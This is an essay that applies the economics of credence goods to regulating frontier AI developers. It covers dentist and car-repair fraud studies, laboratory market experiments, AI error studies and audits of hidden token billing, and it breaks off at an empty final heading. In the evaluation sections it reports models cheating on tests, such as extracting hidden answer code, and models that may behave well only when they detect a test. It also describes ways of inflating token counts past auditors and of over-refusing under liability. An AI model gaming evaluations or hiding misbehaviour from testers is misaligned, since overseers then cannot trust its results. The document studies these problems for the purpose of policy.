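# Regulating AI developers' processes when users cannot judge output quality

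## What does it mean that a buyer cannot judge quality?

Economists call a product or service a credence good when the buyer cannot tell, even after using it, whether it was of the quality or kind they needed. Medical treatment, car repair and company audits are the usual examples. Much of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce also fits this description, since a person who asks a chatbot for a legal opinion often could not have written or checked one. A government that wants to protect such buyers can regulate the product, by setting what the output must achieve or avoid and leaving the method to the producer. It can also regulate the process, by setting how the producer plans and works. Frontier AI developers, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are the newest candidates for both kinds of rule. The choice between the two depends partly on which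 aspects of quality the buyer cannot judge and whether anyone else can judge them.

A patient whose dentist says she needs a filling can ask the price and look at the X-ray before she agrees, although the X-ray means little to her. She can feel the drill, so she knows that she got a filling. Afterwards the tooth does not hurt, but that would very probably be true even if it had not needed the filling. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, an article on this kind of market, gives a similar example from car repair, where new brake shoes work just as well whether or not the old ones were faulty. A later toothache would not prove that the dentist left out something necessary, because a tooth that was sound at the last check-up can start to ache.

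Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, measured how often Swiss dentists recommend unnecessary fillings. They sent one test patient, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 randomly selected dentists. He had a superficial spot of decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines advise against filling such a tooth, and four dentists who were helping the researchers agreed. Fifty of the 180, or 28%, recommended fillings anyway. They proposed between one and six fillings, at an average estimated cost of 535 Swiss francs, and between them named 13 different teeth. Some of this variation may be honest error, but dentists who could offer an early appointment, and so presumably had time to sell, were more likely to recommend a filling. The chance fell by more than a percentage point for each extra day of waiting time.

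### Search, experience and credence

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can determine by inspection before the purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer cannot determine until later. Nelson (1974), in *Advertising as Information*, gives the style of a dress as an example of a search quality and the taste of a brand of canned tuna as an example of an experience quality. A shopper who dislikes the tuna buys another brand next time, and Nelson regarded this choice of whether to buy again as consumers' main control over sellers of experience goods. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods. The threat not to come back has much less force with these goods because buyers cannot tell from the purchase whether they should come back; the patient with the painless tooth, for example,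 will probably recommend her dentist to friends.

Strictly speaking, the three labels apply to qualities, and one good can have qualities of all three kinds. The patient can see the colour of a filling material beforehand and learns within a day whether the filling is comfortable to bite on, but she may never learn whether the tooth needed it. Similarly, someone who does not program but has an AI model write a program can inspect the look of the screen, would experience a crash on the second day, and might not discover a security hole for years.

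Higher quality makes an experience good such as tuna worth more to the buyer, but a credence good only has to be good enough to solve the buyer's problem, and any quality above that level adds nothing. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, a survey of the field (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), gives the example of a car that needs only a motor adjustment. If the garage replaces the whole engine, the customer gets no extra use out of the car and does not notice any difference. A dishonest seller can therefore cheat by doing too little or too much, and a rule that simply demands "high quality" guards only against doing too little.

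### Two senses of the term

Economists have used "credence good" in two senses, which lead to different conclusions about process. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) traces both to Darby and Karni. In the first sense, the buyer can see how well the good serves her but does not know what she needed, as with repairs and medical treatment. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants but can observe neither whether he got it nor the benefit he draws from it. Examples include organic food, low-emission electricity, and tuna caught by methods that spare dolphins. A can of tuna therefore has both an experience quality, its taste, and a credence quality, how the tuna was caught.

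With organic food and dolphin-safe tuna, the hidden quality is itself a process. The customer is paying for a way of farming or fishing, so a rule about how the producer works is a rule about what the customer is buying. With a filling or a brake repair, the customer wants a result, and the producer's process matters only because it makes a good result more likely or gives some evidence of one. AI output is mostly like the filling and the brake repair. Someone who gets a tax calculation from a chatbot wants the right figure, and cares how the developer tested the model only so far as the testing makes the figure right. One exception is a publisher that will use only a model trained on licensed text, because the training process is part of what it buys. For most users, though, somebody still has to show that the process a rule prescribes leads to better output.

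How much a buyer can see also depends on small details of the sale. Dulleck and Kerschbamer open their survey by advising car owners to ask a mechanic who says he must replace a part to put the old one in the trunk. The customer then knows that the mechanic changed the part. If the customer also has the skill to read the wear on the old part, he can tell whether the car needed a new one.

Even an expert cannot judge some qualities by examining the product. *The Quality of Audits* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2004), a study of food certification, calls these Potemkin attributes, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and distinguishes them from ordinary credence attributes. A shopper cannot check an ordinary credence attribute, such as whether food is contaminated, but a consumer organisation, public authority or competitor can have the food tested in a laboratory. A Potemkin attribute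 leaves no trace in the finished good. For example, no laboratory test of an egg will show how the farmer treated the hen. The food that the other strand of economists classes as credence goods in the second sense is therefore largely food with Potemkin attributes.

Jahn and colleagues argue that a firm that has spent heavily on advertising a brand has something to lose if an outsider's test exposes a false claim about contamination, which gives shoppers some reason to believe the claim. But no test can expose a false claim about animal welfare, so making one carries little risk. They therefore recommend inspecting the whole supply chain during production. A Potemkin attribute is thus one that only insiders can observe, unless a producer lets an inspector in or the law forces it to.

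The idea applies fairly well to AI. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) class the fairness of an AI system as a credence attribute, because outsiders can establish it by observing the system many times. A single applicant turned down for a loan cannot see a bias that ten thousand applications would reveal. Under their classification, how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release is a Potemkin attribute, because an outsider cannot find out which tests the firm ran, or what it did about the failures, however often they run the finished model.

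### Why good sellers may leave

When buyers cannot judge quality, worthwhile sales can fail to happen even if nobody sets out to cheat. George Akerlof described this mechanism, called adverse selection, in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose half the cars on offer are sound, worth 100 to a buyer and 80 to the owner, and half are poor, worth 50 to a buyer and 30 to the owner. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, 75, so the owners of sound cars keep them. Buyers work out that only poor cars remain and will then pay no more than 50. The sound cars go unsold, although each sale would have left buyer and owner better off by 20 between them. Akerlof's buyer at least finds out later what he has bought and can warn others, while the buyer of a credence good may never find out. He may still stay away altogether, as Dulleck and colleagues point out, if he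 fears that sellers will charge him for work they have not done. Keeping good sellers in the market also does not by itself secure good treatment, because a used car's quality is fixed before it is offered for sale, but a dentist can treat one patient well and sell the next an unnecessary filling.

### Where a rule can apply

Regulators can step in at different stages of an organisation's work. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), which compares regulatory tools in food safety, industrial safety and pollution control, divides this work into planning, acting and output, and sorts rules by the stage they address. In a meat plant, for example, a limit on the bacteria in the finished meat applies at the output stage. This is product regulation, which the article calls performance-based. A rule on which equipment the plant must install, or the temperature at which it must hold the carcasses,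 applies at the acting stage and is technology-based regulation.

The US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rules for meat and poultry apply at the planning stage. They require a plant to list what could go wrong at each step, identify the points at which it can control those hazards, set a limit for each point, and write down what it will do when a reading goes over the limit. The plant chooses the limits and the equipment. In management-based regulation like this, the firm analyses its own risks, writes a plan to control them and usually has to follow it. Process regulation includes both technology-based rules, for which the regulator must know the right method, and management-based rules, for which it must recognise a good plan.

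Duties to publish information are harder to classify. *Management-Based Regulation* sorts them by purpose. If a government makes firms publish their accident rates to inform the public, disclosure is the goal, and the government still has to choose what kind of rule will achieve it. If the purpose is to make managers pay attention to those rates, the article counts the duty as an elementary form of management-based regulation.

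Licensing, audit and certification are ways to check a seller or a product, and each can cover people, plans, methods or results. Licensing bars anyone from supplying a service without official permission, which the authority grants on proof of training, conduct or organisation. In an audit, an outside party examines whether a firm meets a stated standard. The findings may go to a regulator or a board of directors and never reach a customer. In certification, a third party publicly states that a firm or product meets a standard, though someone else may have examined it. In an example from Cihon and colleagues, a government agency certifies an AI system based on a consulting firm's assessment. They also mention Energy Star, an American programme that certifies the energy efficiency of household appliances, and ISO 9001, an international standard under which certifiers assess how a company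 manages quality. A buyer can learn something about an appliance from its Energy Star label, but from an ISO 9001 certificate he learns about the company's management and has to guess how good its products are.

Licensing also keeps unlicensed sellers out of the market, whereas certification lets uncertified sellers stay and buyers choose between them and certified ones. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim model a market with certification and note that it can split one pool of indistinguishable goods into two separate markets. They also find that certification may leave people worse off overall when it is costly or imperfect.

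### Who else can judge?

All of these instruments require someone who can tell good from bad, or at least sound practice from unsound. A regulator or a hired expert may be able to do this even when a buyer cannot. In the Swiss experiment, the patient could not tell whether he needed a filling, but four reference dentists with no stake in the sale easily determined that he did not. Expertise alone was evidently not enough to ensure sound advice, since all 180 dentists in the sample had it. The rate of unnecessary recommendations also did not change significantly when the patient mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to an online diagnosis service and was curious about the result.

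Expert buyers seem to fare better. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may be healthier to begin with, so the gap is only suggestive. But it fits the view that whether something is a credence good depends on the buyer, so the same operation can be a credence good for one patient and close to an ordinary purchase for another.

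Checking also costs money, and lowering that cost does not always help the buyer. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim, 2025) models a consumer who can pay to verify an expert's recommendation. She gains nothing when verification is prohibitively expensive, because she wastefully rejects recommendations. She also gains nothing when it is free, because the expert, who sets the prices, then captures the whole benefit of the trade. Both sides do well only at costs in between. This result depends on one model's assumptions, but it is a reason not to conclude that better checking tools for users would make oversight unnecessary.

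What a regulator can judge also depends on its instruments. American meat inspectors long relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a routine known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect them, but if an attribute leaves no trace in the meat, an inspector has to be in the plant to check it. If an independent expert can assess the finished output, the buyer's ignorance is a reason to bring in that expert, but no special reason to regulate the process. If nobody can assess the output, process rules are also harder to justify, because nobody can find out whether the required process produces anything better.

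Harm to third parties is a separate problem, which would remain even if every buyer were an expert. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. A farmer who could judge the pesticide perfectly might still have bought it, because the danger fell on the people who lived near the plant. Similarly, a user who asks an AI model for help breaking into a hospital's computers can judge the answer by trying it, and he will be satisfied if it works. Certificates and second opinions would only help him choose a better model. An argument for regulating AI developers based on harm to outsiders therefore does not depend on whether users can judge quality. Proof that users cannot judge AI output would also not, by itself, show that anyone else is in danger.

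## Which AI outputs can users or experts check?

People can easily check some AI output that they could not have produced themselves. Someone who asks an AI model to fix a bug can run the program and see whether the bug is gone. A mathematician can ask for a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a proof checker will accept it only if every step follows from earlier ones. She still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem she had in mind, but that usually takes much less work than checking the proof by hand.

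Checking legal and medical answers usually requires paying an expert. A lawyer can look up every case that a legal memo cites, and a second doctor can examine the patient. Finding omissions costs more than finding false statements, because a lawyer has to redo much of the research to learn which cases the memo left out.

For some outputs, evidence of their quality comes very late or never. A 30-year-old who follows a chatbot's pension advice will know at 65 how much money she has, but not how much she would have had with different advice. A company that lets a model run its computers cannot learn from a thousand uneventful days what the model would do in a situation that comes up once in a million.

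### Do users notice mistakes?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC, is one of the largest studies of errors in AI answers. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Poor sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by inaccuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). For example, in late May three of the assistants named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April, and Copilot's answer also included the date of his death.

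These figures probably overstate the problem for today's users. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three, and the models tested are now more than a year old. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds about six months apart. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were reliable, but some gave outdated facts as current or applied the rules of one part of the UK to the whole country.

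The journalists in the EBU study found the errors by comparing answers with their sources, so the study does not show how many of them an ordinary reader would have noticed. The tone of the answers gave readers little warning of errors, and the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. When asked why two NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

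Experiments suggest that a confident tone affects people. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on about 65% of answers that contained expressions of certainty. The researchers multiplied such reliance rates by how often each model was confidently wrong, and predicted that people would rely on a wrong answer nearly 10% of the time with GPT-4o and 40% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Both models are now old, and the calculation assumes that people rely on a confident answer as often when it is wrong as when it is right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,364 participants in which seeing a model's answers with its stated confidence seemed to make people substantially more confident.

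Asking the model to explain its answers does little to help users tell correct ones from incorrect ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both. Providing sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

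But sources help only if readers open them and the sources support the answer. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's main news every day for a month, according to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*. They gave him 839 web addresses, of which 311 led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary. This was one person's test of one prompt, but it suggests that readers who check the links would waste a lot of time.

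### What users cannot see about the service

Businesses often pay for AI through an API, a connection through which their software sends requests to a model and gets text back. They cannot see which model wrote the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines the possibility that a provider sells one model but secretly runs another. The provider could run a compressed version of the advertised model, or send a random share of requests to a cheaper one. It could also try to recognise test questions and treat them differently.

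An auditor can look for such swaps by sending many requests and comparing the replies with those of the genuine model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test for relays, which are intermediaries that pass customers' requests on to a model. The researchers build a statistical fingerprint of each model from a trusted endpoint, then check whether the relay's replies fit it. They tried this on 16 models from 10 families, with swaps within and between families, and also estimated what share of requests a relay had diverted. An outsider with the right test therefore has a fair chance of catching a swap that the customer would miss, as with contamination in food.

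The size of the bill is harder to check. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of one, and many models write out long reasoning before a short answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), customers cannot see these reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes two ways a provider could exploit this. It could report more tokens than the model produced, which economists who study credence goods call overcharging. Or it could pad the reasoning with irrelevant text, which is closer to overtreatment, where the seller provides more than the buyer needs. A customer could fail to notice the padding even if he could read all of the reasoning.

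Researchers have proposed several audits:

- *CoIn* (2025) has the provider supply a coded fingerprint for every hidden token. The auditor inspects a small sample to verify the count without reading the reasoning, and a second check looks for text that has nothing to do with the question.
- *Predictive Auditing* instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been and compares that with the bill.

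*Token Inflation* (2026) shows how a dishonest provider could defeat both approaches. The researchers got past CoIn by reusing or inventing plausible reasoning, with token counts averaging almost sixteen times the true number. They manipulated PALACE, a predictive auditor, partly by tampering with training data that the provider supplies. A third auditor, which uses a running statistical test, missed a net inflation of about 51% even with access to the full reasoning.

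The attack's success in an experiment shows that the token count is close to what Jahn and colleagues call a Potemkin attribute, because the answer contains little evidence of it. The experiment is not evidence that any provider uses the attack. An auditor who wants the true number probably has to inspect the provider's computers, because a dishonest provider can fake whatever it sends out.

### Do experts do better?

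Experts should find code easier to judge than most AI output because they can run it. Judging it reliably still takes a lot of work, as OpenAI's attempts to build a reliable coding test show. SWE-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. In each task, a model has to fix a real problem in open-source software, and it passes if its fix passes tests it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and kept the 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

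OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. One task's tests accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned. OpenAI picked these 138 because o3 struggled with them, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole set is presumably lower. But even if the other 362 were perfect, the original reviewers had let through about 82 bad tasks in 500, or 16%.

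Faulty tests of this kind make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI also found the opposite problem, contamination, in which the answers were in a model's training data. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks to be broken (27.4%). Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

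In eight months, frontier models went from passing 23.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks to passing 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with the higher score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' version histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that this copying had already led the ranking firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

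Code that passes its tests is therefore less thoroughly checked than it seems, and a user who doesn't program cannot judge whether the tests were good. Experts evidently do better, since they eventually found the faults, but they needed several reviewers per task and a second attempt. Legal memos and diagnoses have no tests to run, so I expect experts to review them more slowly and disagree more.

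### When the model interferes with the test

AI models sometimes cheat on tests, which makes their results hard to interpret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

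The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts. If it counts them as failures, which is its usual method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR regards none of these numbers as robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it.

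The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen similar behaviour. Every model tested for cheating in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempted it at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Asking the models about it afterwards did not help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI staff review transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge they have missed no successful cheating. The review takes time, and AISI expects it to become harder as models improve.

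A model that recognises a test and behaves well until it ends may leave a reviewer nothing to find, unlike a model that cheats. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. It found the model's rather open misbehaviour partly reassuring, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a conventional test before release cannot show whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, because telling the two apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

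### What testers can measure

Some dangerous capabilities are much easier to measure. In many of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a "flag", a hidden sequence of letters and numbers. Reviewers can check whether it found the flag and read the steps it took. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

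AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed better than this trend predicted.

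The measurements have limits. The ranges lack active defenders and defensive tools, so they cannot show how a model would do against a well-protected company. AISI has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models now solve nearly all of them. It also caps how much text a model can process per task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the model can do.

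Success on a range is good evidence that a model has a capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" until AISI received the newer version of Mythos Preview, so an official who had relied on earlier failures would soon have been wrong. Regulators can use these tests to justify restricting a model, but should be much more careful about using them to declare one safe.

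### Credence goods for whom?

Much everyday AI output is a credence good for users but not for experts. A regulator can have experts check a sample of news answers, legal memos or software written for people who cannot program, as the EBU did with news answers. Experts can also check which model is behind an API. A government could set a product standard in these cases, such as a maximum error rate, and have a realistic chance of enforcing it, although the SWE-bench audits suggest that it should budget generously for checking its own tests.

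Hidden token counts, and a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being tested, are also credence goods for regulators outside the company. The developer may learn more about both from its internal records, which gives a regulator a reason to want access to them. But even the developer does not know how advice that plays out over decades will turn out. Inspecting the company would show a regulator how carefully the developer had worked, but not whether the advice was good.

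## What happens in markets where buyers cannot judge quality?

Even when buyers cannot judge quality, some sellers are honest, and how many cheat depends heavily on the rules of the market. Most experiments on this question use a model from Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 survey. In the model, a buyer has a problem, such as a faulty car, that is serious with probability *h* and otherwise minor. He knows *h* but not which problem he has. An expensive treatment solves either problem, and a cheap one solves only the minor problem. The two sides then act in turn:

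1. The seller posts a price for each treatment.
2. The buyer sees the prices and decides whether to go to her. If he goes, he must accept the treatment she chooses and pay one of the posted prices. If he stays away, he keeps a small fixed sum, called his outside option.
3. The seller examines the car, at no cost and without error, and learns how serious the problem is.
4. She gives one of the two treatments and charges one of the two prices.

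The seller can cheat in three ways. She can give the cheap treatment for a serious problem (undertreatment), give the expensive treatment for a minor one (overtreatment), or give the cheap treatment and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). Undertreatment and overtreatment waste resources, while overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, unless fear of it keeps buyers away.

Economists usually study two rules that limit this cheating. Under verifiability, the buyer can see which treatment he got, so the seller cannot overcharge by billing for a more expensive one. Many buyers lack this protection; *How Social Preferences Shape Incentives in (Experimental) Markets for Credence Goods* gives the example of a patient who cannot tell a cheap drug infusion from an expensive one. Under liability, the seller has to solve the buyer's problem, so she cannot undertreat, but neither rule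 forbids overtreatment.

### A worked example

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) works through the model with four sellers who compete for four buyers and meet them only once. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and the cheap one 2. Half of all problems are serious, so *h* is 0.5. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6, and a seller without customers earns nothing. Prices are whole numbers.

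With no rule, a selfish seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher of her two prices, *p*. Buyers expect this. Half the time the problem is minor and the buyer ends up with 10 − *p*. The other half of the time he pays *p* for nothing. On average he gets

0.5 × (10 − *p*) − 0.5 × *p* = 5 − *p*.

The buyer will go to a seller only if he expects to earn at least 1.6, so the highest price he accepts is 3. A seller who charged 2 would only cover her costs. At a price of 3, the buyer earns 2 on average and the seller earns 1. Buyers and sellers together earn 12 in a market with four buyers, and every buyer with a serious problem still has it afterwards.

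Under verifiability, buyers can work out what the seller will do from her margins, meaning price minus cost. If she charges 7 for the expensive treatment and 3 for the cheap one, she earns 1 either way and gains nothing by lying. The model assumes that she is then honest, so the buyer pays 5 on average for a solved problem and keeps 5. At prices of 6 and 3, she would profit only from the cheap treatment and always give it, and the buyer could expect to keep only 2. At 7 and 2, she would profit only from the expensive treatment and always give that, and he could expect to keep 3. Competition therefore pushes sellers towards equal margins, and the market total rises to 24.

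Under liability, the seller must solve every problem but can always bill for the expensive treatment, so buyers look only at the higher price. Her costs average 4, and competition brings the price down to 5. She loses 1 on each serious problem and gains 3 on each minor one, so she earns 1 on average. The buyer still keeps 5, and the total is still 24.

The totals match because prices only divide the gains between buyers and sellers. If every buyer gets the right treatment, each sale creates 10 in value at an average cost of 4, which leaves a gain of 6. If every buyer gets the cheap treatment, each sale creates an average of 5 in value at a cost of 2, which leaves 3.

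In theory, verifiability and liability therefore work equally well. But to use verifiability, the buyer has to know the seller's costs, and few car owners know what a garage pays for parts. Under liability, the buyer only has to read one price, but someone has to enforce the seller's promise.

### What people did in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play this game for money, with the same values and costs. Each group had four sellers and four buyers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. The researchers switched liability, verifiability, competition and reputation on and off independently, which gave 16 versions of the market. Without competition, the software paired each buyer with a random seller. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Sellers who made no sale also got 1.6 in this experiment, more than the 1 they would earn by cheating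 at a price of 3, so theory predicted no trade in the version with none of the four features.

The table gives the results without reputation. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved. It would be 0% if nobody traded and 100% if every buyer traded and got the right treatment.

| Rule | Competition | Buyers who traded | Serious problems undertreated | Efficiency |
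|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Verifiability | No | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| Liability | No | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Both | No | 82% | Impossible | 81% |
| None | Yes | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability | Yes | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Liability | Yes | 99% | Impossible | 92% |
| Both | Yes | 98% | Impossible | 88% |

Liability worked roughly as well as theory predicted. Verifiability had no significant effect on trade or efficiency without competition, and adding it to liability brought no improvement. It did somewhat better with competition, where efficiency was 34% with verifiability and 13% without. The best result without liability came from combining verifiability, competition and reputation, but efficiency was still only 46% and sellers undertreated 36% of serious problems.

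Sellers were more honest than the theory assumes. With none of the four features, 27% of them gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. But buyers still earned only 1.00 per round on average, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by never trading. In the versions with neither liability nor competition, buyers traded in 57% of rounds after a good treatment but in only 32% after an undertreatment.

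Competition lowered prices by about two units and brought in many more buyers, but it didn't make sellers more honest. Before choosing a seller, buyers could compare prices but not the treatment they would get. Reputation also had a limited effect. On its own, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers still undertreated 56% of serious problems. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may hurt customers by making them too trusting. Buyers in their study knew only their own history with a seller, so reviews that pool many customers' experiences might work better.

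### Why seeing the treatment did not help

Verifiability was supposed to work by leading sellers to set prices with equal margins on both treatments, but in the versions without competition or reputation they did so only about 4% of the time. They most often charged 8 for the expensive treatment and 6 for the cheap one. These prices look fair because an honest seller and her customer would each earn 3 on average. But the seller makes 2 on the expensive treatment and 4 on the cheap one, so she earns more by undertreating.

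Equal margins did not guarantee honesty either. When sellers did post them under verifiability, they overtreated 40% of minor problems. Suppose a seller charges 8 for the expensive treatment and 4 for the cheap one, and earns 2 either way. If she gives the cheap treatment for a minor problem, the buyer earns 6. If she gives the expensive one, the buyer earns 2, the same as she does. A seller who dislikes earning less than her customer can therefore overtreat to make their earnings equal, at no cost to herself. Dulleck and colleagues think that such concerns about relative earnings explain much of the failure.

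The result also undermines Dulleck and Kerschbamer's advice that car owners have the mechanic put the old part in the trunk. In the 2011 article, they and Matthias Sutter concede that this cannot be an effective remedy.

### What the laboratory guarantee assumes

Verifiability resembles process oversight because somebody confirms what the seller did, and liability resembles a product rule because the seller has to deliver a result. But liability in the experiment was a perfect guarantee. The rules prevented the seller from giving the cheap treatment for a serious problem, and no buyer had to notice a failure, prove it or sue. The experiment therefore doesn't show that regulators should write product rules and ignore process.

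Outside the experiment, liability requires someone to observe the outcome. Dulleck and colleagues point out that a court often cannot measure whether a medical treatment worked, because patients cannot easily prove that they are in pain. The outcome may also depend on what the customer did afterwards. A court would have similar trouble judging a chatbot's pension advice. The experiment therefore shows only the value of a guarantee that somebody can enforce.

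Verifiability is a very limited form of process oversight, because the buyer learns which treatment he got but never sees the diagnosis. An inspector who saw both could tell whether they matched, and could catch undertreatment as well as overtreatment. So the experiment is evidence against rules that only require a firm to record what it did, but it provides little evidence about rules under which an expert reviews the firm's reasons. An AI developer that publishes a list of its safety tests offers something like verifiability. A regulator who can also see which risks the developer had identified can better judge whether those were the right tests.

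Buyers in the experiment also had it easier than buyers in many real markets, because they saw their earnings after each round and could infer whether the treatment had worked. Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice may never find out whether the advice was good, so a bad adviser's reputation could suffer even less than a bad seller's did in the experiment.

### Fraud outside the laboratory

Field studies confirm that experts cheat in real markets, but they find a different mix of frauds. Overtreatment was rare in the laboratory, at 2% to 6% of minor problems in the versions without competition or reputation. Yet in the Swiss field experiment, 28% of dentists recommended fillings that the patient did not need. Dulleck and colleagues offer several explanations for why medicine is different:

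- Doctors often cannot set their own prices, and the official fees may favour the expensive treatment. In the United States, for example, the frequency of Caesarean sections depends on how much more insurers pay for them than for normal births.
- Diagnosis is uncertain. A doctor whom patients can sue for doing too little has a reason to do too much.
- Insurers usually pay the bill, so patients worry less about unnecessary treatment.

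The point about uncertain diagnosis suggests a risk in making AI providers liable for harm. A provider that had to pay for every harmful answer might make its model refuse too many harmless questions, which would hurt users, who would find it hard to tell that the model was refusing too often.

All three frauds occur in car repair. Dulleck and colleagues cite an undercover study by Henry Schneider in which garages did unnecessary repairs, overlooked defects that needed urgent attention, and billed for parts and labour they had not provided. They also cite a decades-old US Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Taxi passengers in an unfamiliar city face similar risks. A driver can overcharge them by tampering with the meter, or take a detour, which *The effect of priming on fraud* gives as an example of overtreatment.

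The evidence on competition is mixed. Gottschalk and colleagues found that the density of dentists in an area had no significant effect on how often they recommended unnecessary fillings. Rasch and Waibel, who studied corporate garages in Germany, found that more competition reduced the incentive to overcharge. The two studies looked at different frauds in different trades, so their results are compatible, but they give little reason to rely on competition alone. Overtreatment can also depend on the customer. At standard visits, the Swiss dentists recommended significantly fewer unnecessary treatments when the test patient appeared to have a higher social status.

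Information from other customers seems to help more than information about one's own problem. In a field experiment on repairs cited by Erlei (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2023), customers who could diagnose the fault themselves got no better results, but online ratings improved outcomes. This fits the suspicion that reputation had so little effect in the laboratory because each buyer knew only his own history. But ratings can only cover what customers notice, so a chatbot user would learn little from them about errors that other users had also missed.

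### AI models as sellers

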